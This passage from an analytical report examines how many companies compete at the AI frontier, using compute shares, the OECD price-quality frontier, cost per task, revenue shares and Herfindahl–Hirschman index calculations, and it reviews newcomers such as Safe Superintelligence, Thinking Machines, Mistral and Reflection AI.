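The leaders' share of the world's AI compute is also growing. During 2025, OpenAI's compute rose from about 400,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million, while the world total tripled to about 20 million, so its share of all the AI compute ever sold rose from about 6% to 8.5%. Epoch AI considers a case in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

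Compute is a poor test of who can build a good model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 2% of the 2024 threshold, and came close to the frontier. Compute is a better guide to which developers can be the first to try expensive ideas and then serve many customers.

### Developers offering the best model at some price

The most encouraging result comes from a measure that takes price into account. The OECD found that the number of developers on its "AI Economic Frontier" rose from two to eight in the three years to 2026. They included large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China.

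To find the frontier each month, the OECD gives every language model a quality score based on common benchmarks and looks up its price per token. A model is on the frontier if no other model offers at least the same quality for less. For example, suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, B scores 40 and costs $2, and C scores 35 and costs $3. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is better and cheaper. If C's developer cuts the price to $1, C joins the frontier even though its quality hasn't changed.

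Developers usually stay on this frontier for only a few months. In the wider field, the number of language-model developers rose from nine to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. This is good evidence that customers have more choice and that leaders face pressure on prices, but much weaker evidence about who can build the best model, because a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap model that is years behind the best ones.

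Price per token can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did. But it uses so many more tokens that an average task costs $26.54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, compared with $6.24 for Astra. The OECD warns that agents can make AI more expensive to use even as token prices fall.

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the frontier when Artificial Analysis compared models by cost per task on November 17 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The two comparisons use different tests and dates, so the drop from eight to three is not a trend. But a buyer who pays for finished work may have fewer good options than token prices indicate.

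### Shares of revenue and use

The number of major sellers of generative AI has grown from one at the end of 2023 to at least two now, if a major seller is one with at least half the leader's revenue. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models received 69% of spending on generative AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and OpenAI $10.0 billion. Google would be a third major seller if Gemini brought in at least $8.5 billion a quarter, but Gemini's sales are hard to separate from those of Google's other products. Any count based on sales is incomplete because, according to the OECD, data on market shares is hard to obtain.

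Usage is spread more widely. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled only 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in July 2026. Revenue is a better guide to which developers can pay for their next model, though token counts better reflect how widely customers use each one.

Economists often describe concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares:

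HHI = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²,

where each s is a firm's share in per cent. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and a market of four equal firms has 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. Squaring gives large firms much more weight, so adding many small firms hardly changes the result.

Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the market. Six more enter, but two of the original four grow to 40% each, leaving the other eight developers with 2.5% each.

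| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 4 | 10 |
| Share of the two largest | 50% | 80% |
| HHI | 2,500 | 3,250 |
| Equivalent number of equal developers | 4 | 3.1 |

The number of developers has more than doubled, but the market has become more concentrated. Compute may also be growing more concentrated, since OpenAI has increased its share of the world's chips even as the number of language-model developers has grown.

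Revenue, by contrast, seems to have become less concentrated. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's 69% share and Google's 7% alone gave an HHI of about 4,800. If Anthropic and OpenAI now had 80% of the market together and many small sellers had the rest, the HHI would be about 3,400. The two would need around 95% to match the concentration of 2023. The figures for the two years come from different sources, and Anthropic counts partner sales more generously than OpenAI does, but the fall in concentration is fairly clear. OpenAI lost its dominance mainly because Anthropic grew so large, so two companies still have most of the known revenue.

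### Counting SpaceX, Amazon and Meta

SpaceX still trains Grok but rents many of its chips to rivals, Amazon has moved its effort to a single frontier project, and Meta is near the frontier again. Reasonable people could include or exclude any of them. For each measure, the table gives the original count, the count without these three companies, and the count with all three included whatever their results.

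| Measure and cutoff | Earlier number | Late 2026 | Without the three | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten points of the best model | 1 (2023) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Within six months of the best public model | — | At least 5 | At least 4 | At least 7 |
| Enough compute for a frontier training system | 5 (mid-2025) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Best quality at some price per token | 2 (2023) | 8 (April) | 5–8 | 8–11 |
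| Best quality at some cost per task | — | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| At least half the leader's revenue | 1 (2023) | At least 2 | At least 2 | At least 5 |

The ranges for price per token cover every possibility, from all three companies being among the OECD's eight to none of them.

Leaving these three companies out reduces the number that pass the compute test from five to three, because SpaceX and Meta both pass it. They are rich enough to build large data centres even when their models are behind. The ten-point capability and revenue results stay the same, because none of the excluded companies has qualified on either measure so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore the only companies that pass both the ten-point capability test and the compute test.

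The other three may still be in the race. Meta and Amazon still seem to meet the Frontier Model Forum's looser definition. SpaceX is harder to judge because its overall score is less clear, but Grok 4.7's result on office work suggests it is still competitive in some areas.

### How the five companies of 2025 have fared

Five was a common count of frontier developers in mid-2025. Sequoia Capital, looking back a year, named five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* identified the same five based on compute and stated aims.

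None of the five has stopped training frontier models since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the capability rankings, while Meta fell behind and spent heavily to catch up. xAI has changed most, because it is now part of SpaceX and shares its data centres with competitors. Sequoia's pairs are also no longer exclusive, since Microsoft and Amazon now build their own models and each has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

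The *Musings* post's forecast of the leaders' compute was too cautious. It predicted that only Google and OpenAI would be sure to have enough compute in 2026, and questioned whether Anthropic, Meta or xAI had started building early enough. All three now have about a gigawatt or more. The post was right that companies outside the five would struggle to match that. It called the barrier "increasingly insurmountable" for companies without impressive AI work behind them, and no start-up from outside the group is known to have overcome it.

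But the barrier has not kept other developers far from the frontier. Moonshot came within about three months of the best public closed model with much less compute. Five was a good estimate of how many companies could train at the largest scale, but more than five could build a model that competed with the leaders'.

### The newcomers

Sequoia also named DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines as part of a new group, forming in 2025, that claimed to compete more on talent than on compute. DeepSeek has built several models close to the frontier, but the two American start-ups have much less to show so far.

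Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped to start, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. That would have paid for about 5% of a frontier training system in 2026. A comment on the *Musings* post mentioned a rumour that the company was working on models that keep learning while they do a job. The commenter argued that even if this worked, larger rivals might copy the idea and build better models before Safe Superintelligence had built its own data centre. A secret breakthrough could still make the company important, but outsiders can't rank its capabilities without a model to test.

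Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has a model in Artificial Analysis' comparisons. But it lost co-founder Luke Metz to Meta in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). One departure doesn't mean the company has left the race, and Meta hired one person, whereas Microsoft hired most of Inflection's team. Still, it shows that a start-up whose main advantage is its talent can lose that talent to a company that pays more.

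The French developer Mistral is older and still releases general-purpose models, though there is little sign that it is near the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed its coding model Devstral 2 as free to use in July 2026. In the October index, no Mistral model led any of the nine tests or ranked in the top six overall. Mistral raised $645 million in 2024, but a frontier training system cost more than ten times that in 2025.

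Reflection AI is the clearest new American entrant of 2026. The New York company released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on October 16. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam has 501 billion parameters and that Reflection trained it to finish tasks with fewer tokens than other models of its size. By Reflection's own figures, Beam trails the best Chinese models on a widely used test of agents. Amazon's Ergo has since become the best American open-weight model, so Beam is probably more than six months behind the leading closed models.

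Reflection can still find customers, because some American companies and agencies want an open model that isn't Chinese. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company already has deals with several US government agencies and compute agreements worth billions of dollars. But Meta released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open, the day before Reflection released Beam, and Meta doesn't need that model to make money.

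Many of the other newcomers also belong to companies with large existing businesses. Artificial Analysis' page on Claude Fable 5.2 compares 27 models from 16 developers, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the games and messaging company Tencent, the chipmaker Nvidia, and InclusionAI, part of the payments company Ant Group. Unlike Inflection and Adept, these companies can pay for several generations of models before one earns a profit.

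Most newcomers have so far remained behind the leaders, but xAI, founded in 2023, reached the top three of a public ranking within 17 months. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection, which are all younger than xAI, have not.
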